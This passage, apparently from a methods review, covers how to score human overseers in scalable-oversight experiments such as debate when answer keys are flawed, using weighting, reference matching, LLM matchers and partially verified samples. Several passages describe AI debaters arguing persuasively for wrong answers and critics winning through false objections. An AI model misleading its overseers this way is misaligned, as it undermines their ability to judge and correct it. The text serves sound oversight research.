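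The condition fails because difficulty affects both the experts and the overseer. The experts agree on 86% of the questions that the overseer gets right but only 74% of those it gets wrong. Knowing whether the overseer accepted an answer doesn't account for this difference. We could account for it if we knew which questions were hard, but the experts' labels don't measure how difficult each question is for people in general.

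### Reporting and scoring the excluded questions

The easiest remedy is to publish the excluded questions with the reasons for excluding them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. They verified 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and released the other 689 as "uncertain", each with a description of the problem and the kind of expert who might resolve it. Questions from fields where answers are hard to check objectively went into the uncertain group, so using only the other two groups also changes the mix of subjects tested.

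Eight language models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the cleaned set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Most of the larger gain probably reflects real repairs. But Zhai and colleagues also used language models' answers to help find faulty questions, so, as in discrepancy analysis, some errors that the models share with the key may remain uncorrected.

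Medical researchers already have guidance on such openness. Under the STARD guideline, they should report missing and inconclusive results and how they handled them, though Stahlmann and colleagues cite a review in which only a third of studies did this adequately for inconclusive results. De Groot and colleagues also advise comparing verified and unverified patients on everything known about them. Oversight researchers could compare kept and excluded questions by subject, length and required education level. This would show readers how the filter changed the set, but it would not correct the score.

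Scoring the excluded questions separately requires new labels from another source. If two experts give opposite answers to a two-way question, every overseer agrees with exactly one of them, so the overseer's average score against the two is 50% regardless of skill.

Without new labels, researchers can still calculate limits on the overseer's accuracy across the full question set. In the example, the overseer agrees with the key on 680 of the 833 kept questions. Its accuracy on the full set would be 68% if it were wrong on all 167 excluded questions and 85% if it were right on all of them. These limits ignore the few wrong labels that remain in the key. This 17-point range is wide, but it gets narrower as the filter removes fewer questions. The 97 questions excluded from Adversarial MedQA would leave a range of 30 points.

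### Weighting by the chance of being kept

Researchers can also give more weight to the remaining questions of the kind the filter tends to remove. Medical statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and they weight each verified patient by 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient would be verified. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, tested it in simulations where verification depended only on the test result. In one setting with 1,000 patients and a true sensitivity of 60%, the estimate was 75% before correction and 60% after. The Begg-Greenes method gave the same estimates, because the two methods are equivalent when the probability of verification depends only on a single yes-or-no result.

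Weighting is useful for oversight because it doesn't need the overseer's verdicts on excluded questions. If researchers recorded which questions were hard before the experts labelled them, each kept hard question would count as 1 / 0.705 = 1.42 questions and each easy one as 1.04. The overseer's score in the example would fall from 81.7% to 79.3%, and the protocol's measured gain would rise from 3.8 to 4.5 points. The small remaining errors come from the wrong labels.

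Real questions don't divide neatly into easy and hard, so if researchers measure difficulty crudely, the kept questions in each group will still be easier than the excluded ones, and weighting will remove only part of the bias. Alonzo recommends doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of who gets verified with a model of who has the disease and work if either model is right. In an oversight study, both models would probably depend on the same measure of difficulty, so a poor measure could make both wrong. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of question on which experts never agree, because the filtered set contains no examples of it.

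### Adjudicating a random sample of the exclusions

The most reliable remedy is to have a better panel decide the answers to a random sample of the excluded questions, as Day and colleagues recommend for people who test negative. The panel should also be allowed to say that a question has no right answer. Those questions can stay excluded, because an overseer can't be right or wrong about them.

In the example, every question has a right answer and 88% of the excluded ones are hard, so the overseer is right on about 69% of the excluded questions. If a panel that makes no mistakes determines the answers to a sample of 50 of these 167 questions, the margin of error on that figure is about 13 points. This adds only about 2 points of uncertainty to the overall score, because the excluded questions make up a sixth of the full set. Weighting the kept and excluded questions by their share of the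 full set gives 79.5%, close to the true 80%. Overseers would have to judge only the kept questions and the 50 sampled ones.

The two groups would then have answer keys of different quality, a problem medical researchers call differential verification. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for broken elbows in which most patients who tested positive had an X-ray, while most who tested negative had only a follow-up phone call. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each kind of label rather than treating the two as interchangeable. Oversight researchers should likewise show the scores for kept and adjudicated questions side by side before combining them. If the panel also labels some of the kept questions, the researchers can estimate how many wrong labels the filter missed.

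## Open-ended answers

Every method so far works on verdicts from a fixed list, usually "accept" and "reject". But an overseer may write a critique, point to the step where a proof goes wrong, or give their own solution. Researchers have to turn such answers into something they can count before scoring them, and this step adds its own errors.

### Why the standard model needs a fixed list

In the Dawid and Skene model, a rater's error rates are the probabilities of giving one category when another is true. Each way of confusing two categories has its own rate, so a rater has 2 error rates with two categories and 90 with ten. Researchers estimate these rates from how often raters agree. When the answers are written critiques, two people almost never write the same one, so each critique is in effect a category that occurs only once.

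The categories must also mean the same thing on every question. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, point out that this requirement excludes even multiple-choice questions whose options change between questions. It also excludes overseers who name the faulty step, because step 4 of one proof is unrelated to step 4 of another.

Disagreement between overseers is also less informative when answers are open-ended. Two overseers who name different flaws in the same program may both be right, whereas if one accepts an answer and the other rejects it, one of them is wrong.

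### Comparing the answer with a reference

The usual solution is for an expert to write a reference answer, such as a description of the flaw, and for a matcher (a person, a program or a language model) to decide whether the overseer's answer matches it, yes or no. The matcher can also be wrong, so it is a second fallible test in addition to the answer key.

Suppose the overseer's answer is right with probability a and the reference with probability r, independently. Let d be the probability that two right answers are equivalent, and w the probability that two wrong ones are. A right answer is never equivalent to a wrong one. The share of questions on which the two answers truly match is then

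g = a × r × d + (1 − a) × (1 − r) × w

If the matcher recognises true matches with sensitivity Se_M and non-matches with specificity Sp_M, it will report

observed match rate = g × Se_M + (1 − g) × (1 − Sp_M)

Accept-or-reject verdicts are the special case in which d and w are both 1 and the matcher is perfect.

For example, suppose each solution has one flaw, which the overseer names correctly 60% of the time and the reference 90% of the time. When both are wrong, they name the same false flaw 10% of the time. The true match rate is then 54.4%. With a matcher that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the measured rate is 51%, so errors in the reference lower the overseer's score by about 6 points and errors in matching lower it by about 3. If each solution has two flaws, and the overseer and the expert are each equally likely to name either one, d is 0.5 and the same overseer scores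 28%.

Researchers can reverse both steps. The Rogan-Gladen formula, with the matcher's error rates, recovers g from the observed match rate, and the first equation then gives

a = [g − (1 − r) × w] / [r × d − (1 − r) × w]

However, this requires five figures that researchers seldom know. They could bring d closer to 1 by writing a key that lists every flaw, but each extra reference gives the matcher another chance to pass a wrong answer. With five references and a specificity of 95% for each, a wrong answer would pass 23% of the time if the matcher's errors were independent.

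Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how often real matchers err. They used VerifyBench, a benchmark in which a matcher decides whether a response to a reasoning problem agrees with a reference answer. They tested seven language models with the benchmark's standard prompt. Each model's false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to between 9% and 91%, so J ranged from 0.91 down to 0.09, and the smallest model did worst. These matchers only had to compare final results, which should be easier than comparing critiques.

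### Naming the right flaw

Recchia and colleagues used matching on their FindTheFlaws datasets to test whether models could find the actual error in a flawed solution. Each model first judged whether a solution was correct or flawed and described any errors. A version of Claude Sonnet then compared this description with an expert's. Sonnet was instructed to quote the errors in each and call the two equivalent only if both explicitly mentioned the same ones. For science and mathematics, the model being tested had to find the first error in the solution.

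In each cell below, the first figure is the model's specificity, the share of flawed solutions it rejected. The second is the share for which it named the same flaw as the expert.

| Model | Medicine | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% / 66% | 96% / 62% | 99% / 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% / 54% | 92% / 65% | 95% / 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% / 36% | 96% / 53% | 94% / 58% |
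| GPT-4o | 48% / 30% | 75% / 41% | 82% / 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% / 5% | 68% / 31% | 85% / 48% |

The models' scores for naming the flaw in a solution were 12 to 42 percentage points lower than their scores for rejecting flawed solutions, and the two scores sometimes ranked the models differently. In mathematics, Llama rejected slightly more flawed solutions than GPT-4o but named fewer of the flaws. In later tests with newer models, the best scores for naming the flaw rose to 80% in medicine, 69% in science and 87% in mathematics.

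Some of the gap probably comes from the references and the matching. As a check, Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 the correct and flawed solutions together and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's in 78.5% of the science cases and 90.5% of the mathematics cases. Experts can reasonably disagree about which step contains the first error, and a strict matcher will count some of these disagreements as failures. This could account for a good part of the gap in science but less of it in mathematics.

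### Right verdict, wrong reason

The rest of the gap probably comes from models that rejected a flawed solution without finding the flaw. One programming problem in FindTheFlaws is to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. The proposed program skips any height equal to the previous one, so it prints too few numbers when mountains tie. If an overseer rejects the program because it mistakenly believes the heights are sorted in the wrong order, the rejection is still scored as a success under a key that contains only "correct" and "flawed".

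An overseer who objects to almost everything will often be right in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but also 62% of the correct ones. An overseer may also know that an answer is wrong without seeing where the argument fails. This might explain Llama's results in medicine, where it accepted all 62 correct answers and rejected 24% of the flawed ones, but named the flaw the expert had identified in only 5%.

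Bad reasoning is hard to spot when the verdict is right. GPT-4 argued for the right verdict on 648 programs, and programmers found problems with 323 of the arguments. When Recchia and colleagues asked models to find the problems in arguments of this kind, the best model's explanation matched a programmer's 40% of the time. A second programmer's explanation matched the first's only 26% of the time, so the reference explanations or the matching must be unreliable here too.

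A protocol could therefore make overseers' verdicts more accurate without helping them find errors. In a debate, for instance, a critic may win by raising a false objection to a solution that happens to be flawed. Recchia and colleagues argue that we can't be as confident that such success will carry over to harder problems. Researchers who compare protocols should report both how accurate overseers' verdicts are and how often overseers name the right flaw.

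### Asking the same matcher ten times

Researchers often run a language-model matcher several times on the same pair of answers and combine the verdicts. If the repeats erred independently, three would be enough to fit a latent class model without any other rater. Zhang and Martinez tested this with 52,500 verdicts from their seven models, which judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts.

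The repeats were far from independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts by the same model on the same item, once the truth is fixed. N repeats are then worth

N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent verdicts. On the 150 items from the main VerifyBench set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten repeats were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. Further repeats hardly help, because this number can't exceed 1/ρ. A model that misunderstands an unusual notation will usually misunderstand it every time.

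Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial latent class model that allows for this correlation. It gives each item its own probability of a "match" verdict. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose mean is Se_M for true matches and 1 − Sp_M for non-matches. The probability of k "match" verdicts in N repeats is

P(k) = g × BB(k; N, Se_M, ρ) + (1 − g) × BB(k; N, 1 − Sp_M, ρ)

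Here BB(k; N, m, ρ) is the binomial probability of k successes in N trials, with the success probability averaged over a beta distribution with parameters m × s and (1 − m) × s, where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. When ρ is zero, all items of the same kind have the same success probability, and the model becomes the ordinary latent class model.

The matcher's J must be positive to prevent label switching. If ρ is known, three repeats are enough to determine the other unknowns. If ρ is unknown, even four can be too few. Suppose half of the answers truly match, the matcher wrongly accepts 15% of non-matching answers and wrongly rejects 10% of matching ones, and ρ is 0.5. Four repeats would give the same counts if 25% of the answers matched, the matcher wrongly accepted 38% and wrongly rejected 5%, and ρ was 0.71. Five repeats are enough for almost all values of the unknowns, but no number is enough when ρ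 is 1, because every repeat is identical.

Zhang and Martinez compared both models' estimates with human labels in 42 combinations of matcher, prompt and dataset. The ordinary model's 95% intervals never contained the matcher's false acceptance rate. It also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 points, because it treats consistency as accuracy. On the main VerifyBench set, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases, but they were 53 points wide on average. On a harder set, they contained it in only 12 of 21. J was zero or negative in seven of those nine failures.

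The new model is a clear improvement, but repeats are still no substitute for a panel of different models. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 25%, the new model underestimated this total by 10 to 20 points when ρ was 0.75 or 0.9 and there were at least five repeats. With the standard prompt, four of the seven real matchers had a ρ above 0.75. If a matcher accepts both a true match and a false match every time, each gets ten "match" verdicts out of ten, so the model has to rely on the assumed beta shape to estimate how common each is. As with the models of question difficulty, another shape might fit equally well and give different error rates.

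### Measuring the distance between answers

Researchers can measure how different two answers are instead of asking whether they match. Braylan and colleagues calculate the distance between each pair of answers to a question, using a measure suited to the task, and then model those distances. Their simplest method chooses the answer with the smallest average distance from the others, which extends majority voting to answers that never repeat. In one example with three English translations of an Urdu sentence, the distances were 0.43 between the first and second, 0.86 between the first and third, and 0.88 between the second and third, so the method chooses the first translation, narrowly ahead of the second.

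A more elaborate method, multidimensional annotation scaling, also estimates each person's reliability. It treats the answers to a question as points in space, with the best possible answer at the centre, and arranges the points so that the gaps between them fit the measured distances between the answers. It gives less weight to people whose answers tend to be far from everyone else's, then chooses the answer closest to the centre.

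Both methods work best when there is one best answer and people don't share a bias. The distance measure also has to capture the differences that matter. "The dose is too high" and "the dose is too low" share nearly all their words but describe opposite flaws. In simulations, weighting people by reliability helped mainly when at least five people answered each question, which is more than most oversight experiments have.

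Braylan and colleagues tested the methods on tasks that included translations, passages marked in medical abstracts and boxes drawn on images, but not on oversight data. On three sets of translations, with about ten translations of each sentence, the elaborate method's choices scored 0.24 to 0.25 for similarity to a reference translation. A random person's translation scored 0.17 to 0.19, and the best available translation scored 0.36 to 0.49. Combining answers helped, but the method usually didn't find the best translation.

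Distances can also measure agreement. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan and colleagues, 2022) uses them to compute Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. But here too, higher agreement does not always mean higher accuracy. In one of the paper's simulations, annotators marked the positions of body parts in images. Alpha was 0.35 when most annotators were unreliable and 0.31 when most were reliable, which Braylan and colleagues could not explain.

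Distance methods also don't provide a substitute for sensitivity and specificity in the earlier formulas. They estimate how far a person's answers typically are from the truth, which can be used to rank overseers.

### Splitting an answer into yes-or-no items

A rubric replaces one open question with several narrower ones. For the mountain program, the items might be whether the critique mentions ties and whether it gives an input that exposes the bug. Two differently worded critiques can both get full marks, and the earlier methods apply again because each item has only two possible answers.

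The rubric then becomes part of the answer key, with errors of its own. If its author missed a flaw, an overseer who finds that flaw gets no credit. Grading errors also add up when a critique has to satisfy every item. If a grader judges each of five items correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a perfect critique will pass only 77% of the time.

Researchers also can't treat rubric items as independent questions, because one misunderstanding can affect several items. The CELS datasets label each sentence separately, much like a rubric with one item per sentence. On the legal arguments, GPT-4o correctly rejected 56% of 196 flawed sentences. If the sentences were independent, the margin of error would be 7 points. Recchia and colleagues accounted for many sentences coming from the same question and got a margin of 16 points, about what 35 independent sentences would give.

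Three lawyers labelled each sentence of the legal arguments, which is in principle enough to fit a latent class model. But the arguments cover only ten questions, and different lawyers reviewed contract law and evidence law. Recchia and colleagues used a fixed rule instead, counting a sentence as flawed if at least two lawyers objected to it and as correct if none did.

Labels for individual sentences also can't show what an argument omits. A critique may contain only true sentences and still miss the error that makes the solution fail. A rubric can include an item for that error only if the rubric's author already knows about it.

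## Checking a random sample of questions against a better key

Most of the corrections so far depend on an assumption about how the overseer's errors relate to the expert's, and researchers can't tell from the two sets of labels alone whether it is true. They can avoid the assumption by drawing a random sample of the questions and determining the right answers with a more trustworthy procedure than the one that produced the key. Medical statisticians call this partial gold standard evaluation. Verified labels cost more than ordinary ones, but researchers can use them to find the overseer's mistakes even when the expert made the same ones.

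### Where verified labels can come from

Some experiments make verification easy by withholding information from the overseer. When an overseer judges a debate about a story they haven't read, anyone with the full text and enough time can check what the story says without being cleverer than the debaters.

Researchers can check programs by running tests, although the tests can be wrong too, as in BigCodeBench. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Researchers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Outcomes are weaker evidence of whether advice was good, because a sound treatment sometimes fails.

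To get a better key for the sample, researchers can ask experts to work for longer without seeing the AI's arguments or the overseer's verdict. In Zheng and colleagues' study, specialists diagnosed patients from complete records without seeing the models' diagnoses. An oversight study could give its experts days to work instead of minutes.

A better procedure may also become available years after the ordinary one. Koukounari and colleagues expect a urine test for parasite DNA to become the accepted standard for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Among 89 volunteers in Zambia, microscopy found 45 infections and the DNA test found 79. Until then, they suggest giving some of the patients several tests and combining the results.

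Some questions have no better key. *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* considers systems that are more accurate than the experts available to check them, in tasks such as recognising metaphors or spotting emerging technologies. Researchers in that position have to use a range of assumed error rates. If they can verify programming questions but not questions about research strategy, they can use the verified sample to estimate the key's error rate only for programming.

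### The difference estimator

Let A = 1 when the overseer's verdict agrees with the ordinary key, and C = 1 when the verdict is right according to the verified label. Since C = A + (C − A), researchers can estimate the two parts from different sets of questions:

accuracy = average of A on all questions + average of (C − A) on the verified questions

With accept-or-reject verdicts, C − A is zero wherever the key is right. It is −1 where the overseer and the expert made the same mistake, and +1 where the overseer was right and the expert was wrong. The formula can be used without knowing the expert's error rates or assuming conditional independence.

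Suppose the overseer in the running example makes every mistake that the expert makes. The overseer is right on 80% of the 1,000 questions but agrees with the key on 90%. Researchers verify 200 separate questions, which the overseer and the expert have also judged. Both are wrong on about 20 of them, so the average correction is −20/200 = −0.10. The estimate is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, the true value.

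Because the two sets of questions are separate, their variances add:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 2.3 points

The 200 verified questions alone would also give 80% on average, but with a standard error of 2.8 points. Adding the ordinary labels improves precision about as much as verifying 100 more questions would. Drawing the 200 from the original 1,000 would give almost the same precision.

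Researchers can estimate specificity by applying the method twice, first to estimate the share of all answers that are wrong, then to estimate the share that are both wrong and rejected by the overseer. They then divide the second share by the first.

### Giving a poor key less weight

The difference estimator can be less precise than the verified labels alone if the ordinary key is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem for prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. In an oversight study, the overseer's score against the ordinary key takes the place of the prediction:

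accuracy = average of C on the verified questions + λ × (average of A on all questions − average of A on the verified questions)

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 leaves out the ordinary key. With n verified questions and N others, the estimate is most precise when λ = Cov(A, C) / [(1 + n/N) Var(A)], which is 0.74 in the example. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for an overseer who is right 80% of the time, with 200 verified questions and 1,000 others.

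| Ordinary key | Verified questions alone | Difference estimator | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, overseer shares all its errors | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 75% accurate, independent errors | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The guarantee that PPI++ is never less precise than the verified labels alone holds only for large samples, because researchers have to estimate λ from their data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says a central strength of these methods is that they stay valid when the predictions are wrong in unknown ways. Fiedler's simulations support this for language-model judges, since the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap between two models about 95% of the time, however poor the judge was. Nobody appears to have used the method to score human overseers in debates, so only the mathematics supports using it there.

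The gains in the table are modest, so ordinary labels may not be worth buying. If a verified label costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, 1,000 ordinary and 200 verified questions cost as much as 300 verified ones, and both give a standard error of 2.3 points. The combined design is clearly better if a verified label costs 100 times as much or if the ordinary labels already exist.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar choice for training a model rather than scoring an overseer. They assumed that weak labels cost a tenth as much as good ones. With a budget worth 257 good labels, their basic training method worked best with 90% weak labels, among the mixtures they tried. With four times that budget it worked best with 30% weak labels, and with sixteen times that budget it worked best with only good labels.

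### Verified labels in a latent class model

Researchers with several raters can also add verified labels to a latent class model. The likelihood sums over both possibilities, correct and wrong, for each unverified answer, but uses only the term that matches the known truth when an answer has been verified. The verified answers show what the latent class should represent and provide evidence about how raters share errors.

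The earlier example of four equally accurate raters shows how much checking a random sample can help. A latent trait model put each rater's accuracy at 80% and a finite mixture model put it at 85%, and both fitted the 1,000 sets of verdicts perfectly. But the latent trait model implies that all four raters are wrong together on about 33 questions, while the finite mixture model implies only about 2. If researchers verified a random sample of 200 questions, they would expect about seven unanimous mistakes under the latent trait model and probably none under the finite mixture model.

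Albert and Dodd developed this approach in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), four years after their warning about latent class models. They extended two kinds of model to use both verified and unverified cases. Their simulations used six tests that all had the same sensitivity and specificity, and covered both random verification and verification that depended on the test results. They found it easier to choose between models once some cases were verified. They also applied the method to a study of digital X-rays for stomach cancer. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, even a small percentage of verified cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

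Koukounari and colleagues tested the idea under less convenient conditions. They simulated five tests with different error rates on 250 or 1,000 people, of whom 8% or 40% had schistosomiasis. A perfect reference test covered 0%, 20% or 50% of the people. They generated data from each of three models (independent errors, latent trait and finite mixture) and fitted all three to every dataset.

Choosing the wrong model mattered far less than having no verified cases. The hardest case combined 250 people, 8% prevalence and latent trait data. With nobody verified, the average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. Verifying 20% of the people reduced this bias to 10 points at most. With 50% verified, the specificity estimates had little bias whichever model Koukounari and colleagues fitted.

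One recommendation for medical tests is to verify a random subset of at least 20%, and ideally half, of a sample of 250 people. But 20% is only 50 people, and if 8% of people are infected, those 50 will include only about four infections. Likewise, if an AI errs on 8% of questions, 200 verified questions will contain about 16 wrong answers, and an estimate based on those 16 alone would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

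Fitting several models without any verified labels is a poor substitute for checking a sample. Erosheva and Joutard compared four latent structure models in simulations in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*. When the data included people whom every test classified correctly and the sample was large, all four models tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading. They say that at least partial verification is "undoubtedly" the best way to evaluate tests with unknown error rates.

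A latent class model with verified labels can be more precise than the difference estimator if its assumptions are right. *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples* (Lumley, 2017) shows that a model error too small for any test to detect reliably can remove this advantage. In the worst case, the resulting bias can be as large as the extra random error of a method that relies on the known sampling probabilities instead. For an oversight study with only an overseer and an expert, the difference estimator is the better default.

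### Semi-supervised model evaluation

*Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from modelling several classifiers together. Its method, semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), takes the probability that each classifier gives to each possible label and estimates how these probabilities are distributed within each true class. It does this with an expectation-maximisation algorithm that keeps the known labels fixed and infers the others. Because SSME models the classifiers' probabilities jointly, it doesn't have to assume that their errors are independent.

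Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and recognising toxic comments, giving it between 20 and 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its errors in estimating performance were 5.1 times smaller than those from the labelled examples alone and 2.4 times smaller than those of the next best method. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so matching SSME with labelled examples alone would take about 26 times as many of them.

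An oversight study could use language-model judges' probabilities and human overseers' stated confidence as the scores for SSME. But SSME infers the truth of each unlabelled example from these scores, and a persuasive false argument might give a wrong answer the same scores as a correct one. A sample of 20 labels could easily contain no such case. SSME wasn't tested with AI systems that argue for wrong answers, so PPI++ is safer for debates, although its gains are smaller.

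### Drawing the sample

All these methods need the verified questions to represent the rest, which random selection achieves by design. The missing labels are then "missing completely at random", in Alonzo's terms, because nothing about a question affects whether anyone verifies it. Checking only the questions on which the overseer and the key disagree brings back the bias of discrepancy analysis.

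Researchers may still verify some kinds of question more often than others if they correct for this with inverse probability weighting. They should set each question's chance of selection in advance, and that chance must be above zero for every question.

Verifiers also shouldn't replace hard questions with easier ones. If they can't settle 10% of the sample, researchers can calculate lower and upper limits as they would for excluded questions, and the limits will be 10 percentage points apart.

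Researchers who want only the gap in accuracy between two protocols can sample from the questions on which the two verdicts differ, for the same reason as in the comparison of JEV and GPT-6. Suppose overseers are right 80% of the time after both debates and consultancies, with independent errors, so their verdicts on the same answers differ on 320 of 1,000 questions. Verifying a random 200 of those 320 gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the gap, compared with 4.0 points for a random 200 of all 1,000.

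The verifiers must not read the debates. In the running example, the correction comes from about 20 verified questions on which the overseer and the expert are both wrong. If the debates also misled the verifiers on half of these, the correction would shrink to −0.05 and the estimate would rise to 85%.

A correction applies only to the protocol and debaters used to estimate it. In the earlier example of two equally accurate protocols, debate scored 82% and consultancy 74%, because the expert had read the debates and made more of the same errors as the debate overseers. The right corrections are −2 points for debate and +6 for consultancy. Using the debate correction for both would leave the false eight-point gap in place.

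Researchers therefore need a fresh sample whenever they change the protocol or train the debaters further. If the new debaters argue about the same answers, researchers can keep the old verified labels, but overseers must judge new debates on those questions. If the answers are new, researchers need new labels too, since Fiedler found that a language-model judge's error rates differed between two models. Developers should also keep the verified questions out of training, or the debaters may do unusually well on them.

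### When the better key is wrong

If the verifiers make mistakes, the difference estimator measures how often the overseer agrees with them. This agreement rate can differ from the overseer's accuracy by at most the verifiers' error rate. If the verifiers are wrong on 2% of questions, the estimate for the 80% overseer would be between 78% and 82%, apart from sampling error, compared with 70% to 90% using the ordinary key. Researchers no longer have to know how often the overseer and the key make the same errors, but they need evidence that the verifiers rarely err.

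Even rare mistakes by verifiers can badly distort the overseer's measured specificity. Suppose the AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, the overseer has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and verifiers are right 98% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. If the verifiers checked all 1,000 answers, they would mark 68 as wrong, but 19 of those would be correct. Even if the verifiers' errors were independent of the overseer's, the overseer's specificity would appear to be 63%. Koukounari and colleagues assumed a perfect reference test throughout their simulations and left imperfect reference tests to later research.

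To estimate how often the verifiers err, researchers can recheck a random part of the verified sample by a different method. For example, someone could work out by hand what a program should return, then compare this with the automated test. If the two methods agree on all 50 rechecked questions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%. Both methods could also share a mistake, such as a misreading of the question, so the second checker should start from the original question, not the first verifier's notes.
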